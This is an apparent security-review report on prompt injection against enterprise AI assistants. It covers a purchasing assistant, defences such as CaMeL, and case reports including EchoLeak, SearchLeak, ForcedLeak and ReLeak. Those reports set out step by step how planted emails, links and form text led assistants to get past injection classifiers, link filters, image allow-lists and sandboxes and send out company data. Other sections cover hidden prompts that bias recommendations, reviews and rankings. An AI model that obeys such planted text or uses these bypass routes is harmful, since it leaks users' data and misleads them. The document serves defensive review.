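Pant and colleagues prove only that a model can't be guaranteed to make the same decisions about tools and refusals when an attacker rewrites the same content in a different form. Consistency of this kind wouldn't make a model secure, because a model that obeyed every planted instruction, however it was worded, would also be consistent. The proof also doesn't measure how often models fail. In the researchers' own small test, two open models refused all five attacks, although the length and wording of the replies changed. The theory supports David C's cautious claim that injection "may never be totally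 mitigated". It gives a reviewer good reason to disbelieve a vendor that calls its model immune, but no way to rank two vendors that both admit some risk.

A newer method, ASIDE (Architectural Separation of Instructions and Data), changes the model itself. The application marks which tokens are data, and the model rotates their numerical representations by a fixed amount. Nobody can forge this label by typing. Pant and colleagues count ASIDE among the designs their theorem does not cover, which seems generous. They argue elsewhere that even knowing exactly which positions hold untrusted text would not stop that text from influencing decisions. The same objection applies to a perfect label, because the model still has to learn what to do with it. ASIDE also requires fine-tuning, so a vendor that rents a closed model probably can't add it.

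### What a vendor can truthfully answer on AIS-15

Under AIS-15, a control in the AI Controls Matrix, vendors should enable the model to "clearly distinguish" the user's instructions from data. The application can easily make this distinction. Because it fetched the PDF, it can label the text as a supplier's, keep it away from the start of the context and strip forged markers. However, the model's response to the label is probabilistic, so nobody can guarantee that it will treat the text as data.

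An accurate answer would describe the labels, give the attack success rate with them in place, and list the limits that still apply when the model ignores the labels. David C recommends being wary of security products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and preferring suppliers who understand how their product reduces the risk, and that advice applies here too. A useful follow-up question to AIS-15 is what the assistant could do if the model followed a supplier's instruction.

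### Three conditions for stealing data

The answer depends on what the assistant can reach. Willison describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The supplier assistant meets all three conditions through its internal search, the suppliers' PDFs and its email tool. Willison (2025) notes in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* that Microsoft 365 Copilot also met them in the EchoLeak attack.

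Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft, however the attacker words the planted text. Willison lists more than a dozen affected products, and in almost every case the vendor fixed the problem promptly, usually by blocking the channel through which the data left. A filter that catches 95 percent of attacks leaves all three conditions in place, so an attacker can keep rewording the text until a version gets through.

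Buyers can also create the combination by connecting tools. Willison explains that GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol met all three conditions on its own, because it could read issues that anyone can file in public projects, read private code, and publish changes. More often, each tool meets one condition and looks harmless to a reviewer who assesses it alone. The vendor can't control which tools a buyer adds later, so someone at the manufacturer has to repeat the check for the whole set.

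The three conditions test only for data theft. Red Hat describes a broader version from Tim Kellogg, in which the third condition is any ability to change state or exfiltrate data. This version also covers an agent that deletes records or makes payments. Neither version covers a steered recommendation, which doesn't require a way to send data out.

### The seven stages of promptware

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) objects to the SQL comparison for a different reason, that it makes the consequences look too small. SQL injection typically affects a database, whereas prompt injection can misuse any permission or tool the application has. The paper calls these attacks "promptware", meaning malware that runs as a prompt, and divides them into seven stages. The stages are listed below as they apply to the supplier assistant, with the main controls against each.

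| Stage | In the supplier assistant | Controls that can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | A planted instruction in a bid enters the context | Input filters; fixing the plan before reading; separate models for instructions and data |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model to do something its training or system prompt forbids | Safety training; role markers; fixed input formats |
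| Reconnaissance | The text gets the model to reveal which files and tools it can use | None listed |
| Persistence | The text stays in the document store or the assistant's memory | Cleaning stored documents; approval for memory changes; resetting memory |
| Command and control | The assistant keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | Input filters; preventing persistence; blocking downloads from unknown sites |
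| Lateral movement | The assistant copies the text into emails that other assistants process | Detecting copied text; minimal tool permissions; isolating data sources |
| Action on objective | Price history leaves the company, or the wrong supplier wins | Human approval; policy checks; sandboxing; monitoring |

In the AI Controls Matrix, input validation (AIS-09) acts mainly on initial access, and prompt differentiation (AIS-15) acts mainly on privilege escalation. Agent boundaries (AIS-11) and sandboxing (AIS-13) act on the last two stages. A vendor with strong answers on only AIS-09 and AIS-15 has concentrated on initial access and privilege escalation, where Brodt and colleagues find that most defensive research has also been done. They list no control for reconnaissance, although an assistant with fewer connections has less to reveal.

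Attackers can skip stages. If the model would normally carry out a request, the attacker does not need privilege escalation. Steering a model's recommendation may require only initial access and the final action, so even a vendor's excellent controls on memory, downloads and copied text might not make this attack harder.

Brodt and colleagues mapped the attack stages in 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. Four or more stages appeared in none of the three cases from 2023, seven of the 12 from 2024, and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. No attack covered more than five. These counts show that attackers gained more options as products acquired memory and tools, but they can't measure how often companies suffer such attacks, because the collection consists of prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations.

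### Separating planning from reading

If the model can't enforce a boundary, the software around it has to. David C reports a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when an LLM processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. While a supplier's PDF is in the context, the assistant could then do only what the supplier may do, so it couldn't search the price history. The rule is sound but also blocks legitimate uses, since a purchaser may well want to compare bids with past prices.

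*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes using two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives outside text. A quarantined model processes the outside text and has no tools. Its results go into named variables, which the privileged model can pass on without seeing their contents. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's CaMeL builds on this design and closes a gap in it.

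Suppose the purchaser asks the supplier assistant to find the cheapest of the three bracket bids and email that supplier to confirm the delivery date. CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

1. The planning model receives the request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the PDFs. It writes a short program:

```
bids = get_bids("steel brackets")
offers = ask_reading_model(bids, form=[price, email])
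best = cheapest(offers)
send_email(to=best.email, body="Please confirm your delivery date.")
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the PDFs and tags them as coming from suppliers.
3. The reading model receives the PDFs and fills in the form. It has no tools. In a related system, *SPA* (2026), the reading model also has no memory of the plan, and its replies must fit a fixed format.
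4. The interpreter gives each price and address the same tag as the PDF it came from.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a policy, for example that the recipient is in the manufacturer's supplier register. If the address is unknown, the purchaser has to approve it.

Suppose one of the PDFs contains an instruction to find the price history and email it to an outsider. The reading model may try to follow the instruction, but it can't search or send anything, and the program has no step that opens the price history. If the planted text instead supplies a false contact address, Willison's original design would send the planned email there, because the reading model provides the address, but CaMeL's policy check catches this.

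Under the guarantee defined in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), the user's request and other trusted information determine every possible sequence of tool calls. Untrusted data can affect which of the planned branches the program takes, but can't add one. Security policies separately restrict the data that goes into each call. A reviewer whose vendor uses such a design should ask which policies are switched on, because without them the false address gets through.

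### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

These designs make agents less flexible on purpose. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) introduces researchers' work on patterns that prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". In CaMeL, much of the difficulty comes from writing the program before seeing the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to document the format of every tool's output in advance to get reasonable results.

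Even with no security policies set, CaMeL lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step professional work, by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop averaged 13.4 points.

Policy checks further reduce the number of ordinary tasks completed. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a common benchmark for injection against agents. It completed 66.7 percent of ordinary tasks with policy checks off and 37.5 percent with them on. There were only 16 tasks, each run three times, so the margins of error are wide, but a second model also fell to 37.5 percent. In the *SecureClaw* (2026) tests on all of AgentDojo, CaMeL blocked every attack and completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that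 CaMeL completed 27.5 percent of tasks on newly generated cases, compared with 90 percent for PromptArmor, a defence that let more attacks through.

Garby and colleagues and the SecureClaw team compared CaMeL with their own designs, so they had less reason to make it perform well. But Ilia Shumailov, who helped design CaMeL, also helped measure the 21.6-point loss. The loss is clearly substantial, though it seems to shrink as models improve. None of these tests involved purchasing. An assistant that repeats a few predictable tasks would probably lose less than a general one, and the manufacturer can check this in a trial with the policies switched on.

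Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and Willison worries that users who face constant approval requests will start approving everything. A purchaser who approves forty supplier addresses a week, for example, may not look closely at the next one.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee depends on the tracking code being correct. Garby and colleagues found that inserting untrusted text into a longer string could make CaMeL treat it as trusted. They also found that steps a program skips can leak information. If a program changes a variable only when a secret balance is low, an unchanged variable reveals that the balance is high, but CaMeL doesn't mark the variable as secret. CaMeL has no formal proof ruling out such errors, whereas Garby and colleagues provide a computer-checked one for their own system.

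Protection can also fail between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each running CaMeL without policies, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. They then asked the agents to summarize the applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents through separate channels, which lowered the task completion rate on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points. A vendor that isolates each agent should be able to explain how its agents pass text to one another.

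For a purchasing department, the most serious gap is false content. Suppose a bid lists brackets at $5.60 each, but hidden text gets the reading model to enter $4.10. Both are valid prices. The interpreter can identify the number as supplier data, but the other two prices are also supplier data, and the program can't compare bids without using them. The program then picks the wrong supplier without breaking any policy. Red Hat describes type-directed privilege separation as passing on only approved types of data and no free text. This would keep a planted sentence away from the planning model but would still let the false number through.

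Garby and colleagues found the same limit in their own system. Their agent's task was to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request. Tracking showed that the file was untrusted, but the user had asked the agent to act on it. Blocking every payment based on a file would have stopped both the attack and the legitimate task. According to *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), such controls "cannot by themselves establish the correctness of an authorized decision". In the bracket purchase, someone would have to open the bid and check the price.

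## Case reports: company data taken through AI assistants

An attacker who wants a company's price history has to get data out of the company, unlike one who only plants a false price in a bid. Since 2025, security researchers have demonstrated several ways to get data out through AI assistants that companies were already using. The filters and browser rules around a model might keep data inside even when the model follows planted instructions, but researchers found a way past them in the products below.

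### EchoLeak: one email to Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and Teams chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team at the security company Aim Security, reported to Microsoft that an outsider could steal this material by sending a single email. Microsoft recorded the flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711.

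Aim's own account is *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) is a later case study written for a symposium of AAAI, an association of AI researchers. Reddy and Gujral worked only from public material and did not reproduce the attack, so their paper explains Aim's evidence but doesn't independently confirm it.

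The attacker can't use Copilot and can only send email to an employee. The employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, and only has to ask Copilot an ordinary work question at some later point. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Copilot searches for material related to the question and retrieves the attacker's email. To match as many questions as possible, Aim wrote a long email with sections on common workplace subjects, such as onboarding and leave. No rule kept strangers' email apart from internal files.
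2. Microsoft's injection classifier, a filter that should catch hostile text before the model receives it, lets the email through. Aim had addressed the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so they resembled ordinary business correspondence.
3. The model follows the instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in its context and adds it to a web address on the attacker's server.
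4. Copilot's output filter should delete links to outside sites. But Markdown, the notation that Copilot uses for formatting, has several ways to write a link, and the filter missed some of them.
5. A link would still need a click. Aim had the model present the address as an image instead, because browsers load images automatically.
6. The page's content security policy, a list of sites from which the browser may load images, should block the attacker's server. The list included Microsoft Teams, however, and a Teams preview service would fetch any address it received. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server, with the stolen data in the address.

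The employee would have noticed a broken image at most. Aim also worded the email so that Copilot left it out of the sources for its answer.

Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so a reviewer who asked only about its outgoing tools would have found nothing wrong. Each safeguard also worked against a simple version of the attack. According to Reddy and Gujral, the classifier would have flagged a crude instruction, and the filter did remove ordinary links. Aim kept adjusting the attack until it found a gap in each safeguard. Its first route past the image policy used Microsoft's file-sharing service, SharePoint, and required the employee to accept an invitation. Aim later found another route through Teams. A vendor that tests only with well-known attack phrases could record a perfect score on a product with all of these gaps.

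Aim calls the third step an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the company made the model use internal data without the user's consent. The rule David C reported, which lowers a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text, would have prevented this violation.

Reddy and Gujral list eight defences and mark which of them would have stopped the automatic leak. In their assessment, lists of approved addresses, a strict browser policy, a controlled image server and human approval would have worked, while labelling outside text and monitoring outgoing traffic for personal data would not. This is plausible, but a reviewer shouldn't cite it as a test result. They call the mapping theoretical in its caption, and although they mention "our tests" in the text, they make clear in the limitations section that they ran no experiments. They also mark answering from internal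 sources by default as a failure, which conflicts with their statement elsewhere that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects.

### What Microsoft fixed, and what the records establish

Microsoft began working on a fix in the spring and completed it in May 2025 with a change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Public disclosure followed on June 11. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and less common link forms from outside content. They add that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. These changes make it harder for data to leave and give outsiders less influence over Copilot's context, but they don't teach the model to distinguish a stranger's request from its user's.

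It is less clear whether customers could have protected themselves earlier. Ravia wrote that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, a page of questions and answers, attributes the problem to Copilot's default configuration and mentions a setting that makes Copilot ignore external email. Both statements could be true if the setting was added with the fix, but Aim doesn't say when it was added. A company using Copilot should check how this setting is configured. A purchasing department may not want Copilot to ignore external email, since many of its questions would be about suppliers' messages.

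Severity scores also need interpretation. The usual formula, CVSS, converts answers to a fixed set of questions into a number from 0 to 10. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 and NIST, the US standards agency, scored it 7.5, according to the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025). Both concluded that the attacker needs no account, the victim needs to do nothing, and the loss of confidentiality is high. Microsoft also judged that the damage extends beyond the flawed component and that an attacker could alter some data, while NIST disagreed on both points. Ravia went further than either and described a "complete compromise" of Copilot's data integrity, but the attack copies data and leaves the originals unchanged.

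The database entry also includes an automatic forecast from November 2026, which puts the probability of exploitation at about 7 percent, higher than for 94 percent of rated flaws. Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak 18 months before that forecast. Such forecasts are more useful for software that customers have to patch themselves, so a reviewer should check whether a flaw in an online service is still open before considering its forecast.

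Nobody has reported malicious use of EchoLeak. Microsoft confirmed to Aim that the flaw had affected no customers, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded exploitation as "none" three days after the disclosure. But neither Ravia nor Reddy and Gujral explain how Microsoft checked. Customers would have had trouble checking for themselves, because the attack left little behind except an ordinary-looking email.

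### SearchLeak: one click, a year later

*SearchLeak*, published by the data security company Varonis on June 15, 2026, describes another attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot through Enterprise Search, which finds information in a company's email, meetings and files. An employee has to click a link once for the attack to work.

The link leads to a real Microsoft address, so phishing filters are less likely to block it. Like many search pages, Enterprise Search accepted a query in the link. Copilot treated that query as instructions and carried them out when the page opened. In the demonstration, it searched the employee's mailbox and put the title of an email into the address of an image.

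Microsoft's safeguard against this converted the model's output into plain text so that the browser would not act on it, but only after the answer was complete. Answers appear on screen piece by piece as the model generates them, and the browser requested the image before the conversion happened. Programmers call this timing flaw a race condition.

The browser would not load images from the attacker's server, but it would load them from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's image search fetches a picture from any address the user supplies. The browser sent the request to Bing, and Bing's server then requested the attacker's address, which contained the email title.

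Varonis points out that the race condition and the misused Bing function are well-known types of web flaw, which a good penetration tester could find without knowing anything about LLMs. Ravia had published Copilot's list of approved image sites in 2025, and it included bing.com. Microsoft closed the Teams route after EchoLeak, but attackers could use another address on the same list for the same purpose. Varonis had already used the injection method in Reprompt, its attack on the consumer version of Copilot, and its researchers were surprised that it also worked in the enterprise version. Reviewers should ask a vendor whether a fix covers every edition of the product.

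SearchLeak has features of both direct and indirect injection, because an outsider writes the text but it reaches the model as the user's own request. Designs such as CaMeL trust the user's request, so if one accepted requests from links in the same way, its planning model would write the attacker's instructions into the program. Security policies could still stop the data from leaving. A simpler protection would be for the page to show the query and wait for the employee to press a key before submitting it.

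Varonis says an attacker could reach emails, calendar entries, SharePoint documents and anything else the employee can access through Copilot. In its worked example, the attacker gets only one email's subject line, but even that can be serious because some subject lines contain login codes.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory from June 4, rates the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, as critical, marks it as not exploited, and states that Microsoft has fully mitigated it. The advisory doesn't mention prompt injection and classifies the flaw as "command injection", so a reviewer who searches Microsoft's advisories for "prompt injection" could miss it.

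Microsoft gave SearchLeak a CVSS score of 6.5, which is medium severity. The National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). SearchLeak scored lower than EchoLeak, which got 9.3, partly because it requires the user to click. Microsoft also judged that the damage from EchoLeak extended beyond the flawed component, but that the damage from SearchLeak did not. If it had made the same judgment for both, SearchLeak would have scored 7.4. CVSS scores are therefore a poor way to rank these attacks, even when the same vendor assigns them.

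Microsoft gave its advisories for SearchLeak and EchoLeak the same title, so the two flaws are easy to confuse. GCVE (2026) lists another Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-42827, under that title. Varonis later found a further set of Copilot flaws, CoSnitch, which let attackers use malicious links and plant lasting entries in the assistant's memory. Microsoft fixed them under CVE-2026-24301, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Including the CVE number in a question to Microsoft makes clear which flaw is meant.

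### ForcedLeak: a web form and an expired domain

Outsiders can also get text into a company's systems through a form on its website. Salesforce sells software for managing customer relationships, and its Agentforce platform lets companies build agents that work with their customer records. Noma Security reported ForcedLeak, a flaw in Agentforce, on July 28, 2025.

The attack used Web-to-Lead, a feature that turns a submitted website form into a sales lead. Conference visitors might fill in such a form, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*. The attacker puts instructions into the form's description field, where a real prospect would rarely need more than a few sentences. The field accepts up to 42,000 characters, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025), a warning from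 Thailand's computer emergency team.

The planted instructions have no effect until an employee asks the agent to process the lead. According to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, the agent then follows them along with the employee's request, searches the customer database for sensitive information, and creates an image request that sends the results to the attacker's server.

As with Copilot, a content security policy should have blocked the image. But one of the domains on Salesforce's list of trusted addresses had expired, so anyone could register it and receive whatever the agent sent there. The list was presumably correct when Salesforce wrote it, but became unsafe when the domain registration lapsed, without any change to the agent or the model.

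Every organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on was exposed, according to The Hacker News (2025). A company may have set up its web form years before anyone proposed an agent. If the security team reviews only the agent, it may not notice that strangers have been writing to the customer database through the form. The manufacturer could have the same problem with a supplier registration form.

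Salesforce began enforcing lists of trusted web addresses for its agents on September 8, 42 days after Noma's report. It also re-secured the expired domain, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak. Salesforce's fix stops agents from sending data to untrusted addresses, but planted text in a lead might still affect what the agent tells an employee about that lead.

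In August 2025, Salesforce also started requiring a person's confirmation before agents took certain actions, such as cancelling an order or resetting a password, according to its *Security Advisories*. This usefully limits what an agent misled by prompt injection can do. It would probably not have stopped ForcedLeak, though, because the data left through an image and the agent never needed to take any of those actions.

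The evidence on misuse is weaker for ForcedLeak than for EchoLeak. Salesforce declined to tell The Register (2025) whether anyone had abused the flaw. ForcedLeak has a severity score of 9.4, but it has no CVE number and does not appear in Salesforce's list of advisories up to early October 2025. A reviewer who checked only these official records would have missed it.

### Settings and sandboxes that did not hold

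Two other disclosures involve limits that a customer would reasonably have relied on. Atlassian's Rovo is an assistant that works with a company's Jira task tickets and Confluence documents. Organisations can control whether Rovo may search the web. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports that an indirect injection bypassed this control and sent tickets and documents to an attacker's server without the user clicking anything. PromptArmor is a security company that shares its name with the defence mentioned earlier.

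A setting can only block the functions that the programmers connected to it, and a reviewer can't tell from its name which ones those are. The web search control in Rovo's settings was therefore not enough to show that Rovo had no route to the outside world, though a reviewer might have thought it was. The vendor should be able to show what happens when someone plants a test instruction while the setting is off.

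Rovo had a separate flaw, RovoBlast, that could make the assistant send out company data when a user clicked a single crafted link. Mascellino (2026) reported it in August in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, and Atlassian has fixed it. Attackers could also use a link to exploit SearchLeak, a flaw in another vendor's enterprise assistant.

The newest case also involves Copilot. On December 3, Simonovich (2026) disclosed three zero-click attacks in *ReLeak*. The team that found EchoLeak, now part of the network security company Cato Networks, also found these attacks. Each begins with an email that can stay unread in the inbox. When the employee makes an ordinary request, Copilot retrieves the email and follows the instructions hidden in it.

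According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the three attacks send data out in different ways. One uses an image address, another a link to a saved file, and the third code that runs in Copilot's sandbox. Microsoft's documentation described a block on outgoing traffic from the sandbox, but the block failed. Under the AI Controls Matrix, an auditor looks for both limits on outgoing connections and reports from people who tried to break out. An auditor who relied on the documentation alone would have wrongly concluded that the block worked.

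The image route went through Bing, according to NEXO CAUSAL's *ReLeak* (2026), an article in Portuguese. Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak by June 4 but did not patch the first ReLeak attack until September 17, so some route through Bing probably remained open over the summer. It patched the other two attacks on November 11 and 15.

Cato knows of no customers affected by ReLeak. Its researchers nevertheless complained that "too little progress has been made" in the year since EchoLeak (Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*). Cato sells AI security products, so it benefits when buyers believe this. But an unread email was enough to extract data from Copilot in both 2025 and 2026, which supports the complaint at least for that product.

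### The cases side by side

| Case | Entry | Data reached | Exit | User action | Fix | Evidence of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Email | Anything in Copilot's context, including files and chats | Image loaded through Teams | An ordinary question | Server-side change, May 2025 | None found |
| ForcedLeak, 2025 | Website form | Customer records | Image request to an expired domain | Asking the agent to process a lead | Trusted addresses enforced, September 2025 | Salesforce declined to comment |
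| SearchLeak, 2026 | Query in a Microsoft link | Email, calendar and files | Image loaded through Bing | One click | Server-side change, by June 2026 | Microsoft lists none |
| Rovo, PromptArmor's finding | Planted text | Jira tickets and Confluence documents | Request to the attacker's server | No click | To be confirmed with Atlassian | Not established |
| ReLeak, 2026 | Unread email | Confidential information from internal email | Image address, saved file link or sandboxed code | An ordinary request | Three patches, September to November 2026 | None known |

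All five attacks meet Willison's three conditions for data theft, although in SearchLeak the untrusted content came through a link that looked like a normal search. Willison regarded EchoLeak as an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. Aim claims only that EchoLeak was the first zero-click attack on a widely used AI product that didn't depend on specific user behaviour.

The attacks were more alike in how they sent data out than in how they got in. EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ForcedLeak and one of the ReLeak attacks all sent data out in an image URL, and in the first three the request went to a site the vendor had approved. A list of approved sites controls where the browser sends its request, but not what the site does next or who later owns the domain. Varonis recommends treating any approved site that fetches user-supplied URLs as a possible route for data theft.

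The manufacturer can therefore ask the supplier assistant's vendor which sites the chat window loads images from, who owns each domain, and whether any of those sites fetch content from other addresses. It can also ask whether the output filter runs before the browser displays anything. Most web developers could answer these questions in an afternoon, and the answers don't depend on how well the model resists injection. The simplest answer would be that the chat window loads no outside images, which a purchasing assistant probably doesn't need.

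### What a published case can and cannot tell a buyer

A case report shows that company data could be taken through a shipped product while the vendor's safeguards were running. The central finding is hard to doubt when the vendor confirms and fixes the flaw, as Microsoft and Salesforce did. This is stronger evidence than a laboratory test on an invented application, which is open to the objection that a real product would have had better defences.

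The cases in the table don't establish how common such paths are. Researchers publish the attacks that work, rarely mention the products they examined without success, and choose famous targets. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, according to Reddy and Gujral, so a flaw in it attracts far more attention than one in a small vendor's purchasing assistant. The number of attempts that produced these cases is unknown, so they can't be used to calculate a rate.

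Counting cases is a bad way to compare vendors. Copilot appears more often in these reports than any other product, but this may reflect how many people are looking for flaws in it and how openly Microsoft records what they find. Microsoft says in its SearchLeak advisory that it published the advisory for transparency, since customers had nothing to install. A small vendor with no published flaws may have a secure product, or outside researchers may never have examined it.

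The companies that discovered these flaws also sell AI security products. In its question-and-answer page on EchoLeak, Aim warns that existing public guardrails do not stop such attacks, then offers its own as protection. Noma had recently raised $100 million for its AI agent security platform when it disclosed ForcedLeak, according to SecurityWeek. These interests give a company reasons to choose a dramatic name and emphasise the worst outcome, and perhaps to present a familiar weakness as a new kind of threat. They don't cast doubt on a flaw that the vendor has confirmed. A reviewer can rely on the steps of the attack and the vendor's fix, and treat the discoverer's forecasts and product advice as marketing.

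What "no known exploitation" means also depends on who says it. Microsoft runs Copilot's servers and may have records that would reveal an attack. Cato can only report what it has heard. Salesforce refused to answer, which leaves customers without even a statement from the vendor but doesn't suggest that an attack took place. A buyer can ask which logs the vendor searched, how far back those logs went, and whether they would have recorded an image request like the ones in these attacks.

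The most useful question to ask a vendor about a past flaw is what it did after the fix. EchoLeak sent data out through one address on a published list, and a year later SearchLeak did so through another. A vendor that has learned from its own case should be able to show that someone checked the other addresses.

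## Case reports and experiments: altered answers and unsafe output

A supplier that wants the bracket contract only needs the supplier assistant to recommend its bid. This attack sends no data out of the company, so restricting links and images does not stop it. Researchers have collected many real attempts of this kind, mostly without checking whether they worked. Others have measured success in experiments by comparing answers with and without the planted text.

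### Links that plant a recommendation

Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (February 2026) describes businesses that try to add themselves to the memory of other people's AI assistants. Their websites carry a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in, much as SearchLeak put a query into a link. The prompt contains instructions to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants keep such notes between conversations, so one click could affect answers weeks later.

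Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this type from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts tried to store whole paragraphs of marketing copy. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including a ready-made software package, whose makers advertise them as search-engine optimisation for LLMs.

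These are counts of attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many memories changed or whether any assistant later gave a different recommendation. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its example of a finance chief who signs a cloud contract based on poisoned advice is hypothetical.

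The supplier assistant would be vulnerable if it had a memory and accepted prompts from links. A purchaser might use a link to summarise a bracket maker's article in March and get a biased comparison of three bids in June, and inspecting the bids would not reveal the cause. Microsoft advises users to review their saved memories, and security teams to search for links that open an assistant with a prompt containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". The manufacturer can also ask the vendor whether anything can enter the assistant's memory without the purchaser's confirmation.

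### Hidden orders to AI reviewers

Academic peer review resembles purchasing in that an interested outsider submits a document, and the person judging it may hand it to an LLM. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 preprints (papers posted before peer review), according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. The authors typically used white text on a white background.

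Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched the preprint site arXiv for typical phrases and found 18 such papers. Ten contained only an instruction to write a positive review, three contained only an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained an outline of the whole review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to admit. An editor would have more trouble spotting a review written from such an outline, because it would look balanced.

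A phrase search finds only the wording the searcher thought of, so 18 is a minimum and can't be used to calculate a rate. The same searches on four other preprint sites found nothing. Some people defended the hidden text as a trap for reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin replies convincingly that an honest trap would contain a neutral instruction, such as one to review a different paper, whereas all of these instructions favoured the authors.

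Lin does not show that any of the 18 papers got a better review. In a brief, informal test, the hidden prompts had no effect when the user explicitly asked for critical comments. A purchaser could likewise ask the assistant for the weaknesses of each bid, but a single test is weak evidence that this would work.

### False warnings in email summaries

Attackers can also use planted text to deceive the person reading the answer. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a flaw that a researcher reported to 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI. The attacker sends an email containing an invisible instruction. When the recipient clicks "Summarize this email", Google's Gemini adds a warning to the summary that the recipient's password has been stolen, along with a phone number that the attacker answers.

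The email needs no link or attachment, so a filter that looks for those finds nothing. The warning is also more credible because it appears in Google's own interface rather than in a stranger's message. Figueroa suggests removing invisible text before the model receives the email, and checking summaries for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language. Checking summaries this way would also flag many legitimate ones, since business emails often contain a phone number.

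This was a demonstration. Google told reporters it had seen no sign of anyone using the method, according to SC Media.

### How far planted text moves a score

In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured how a hidden instruction affected twelve models' reviews of 898 real conference papers. They altered a font so that a line at the top of each paper looked like a copyright notice to a human reader, but software extracted it as an order to write only a positive review. The models reviewed the papers with and without this line.

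Of the papers that each model had first scored below 8 out of 10, Gemini 3 Flash raised 71 percent to 8 or more when the hidden line was added, GPT-4o-mini raised 67 percent, and GPT-5.4 raised fewer than 2 percent. A vendor that switches models to save money could lose most of its resistance to this attack, even if its own code stayed the same.

A weakness of the design is that some papers chosen for their low scores are likely to score higher the second time by chance. Li and colleagues reduced this problem, but didn't fully remove it, by turning off the deliberate randomness in the models' output. Chance can't explain 71 percent, but it could explain part of the result for GPT-5.4, which raised the scores of 9.5 percent of its low-scoring papers, though usually to a score still below 8.

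An attack's success rate can mislead without a baseline. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) reports that simple hidden prompts achieved acceptance rates of up to 100 percent, but many of the models accepted more than 95 percent of papers with no hidden prompt. A security reviewer who gets such a success rate from a vendor should ask what the system did with clean documents.

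### Ranking job applicants

In a purchasing decision, the order matters more than the score. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, had two models rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job. They added one sentence to a single résumé and compared its rank with and without the sentence, over 100 rounds with the résumés in random order. The sentence added no qualifications and either described the candidate as exceptionally well qualified or instructed the model to rank the candidate above all others.

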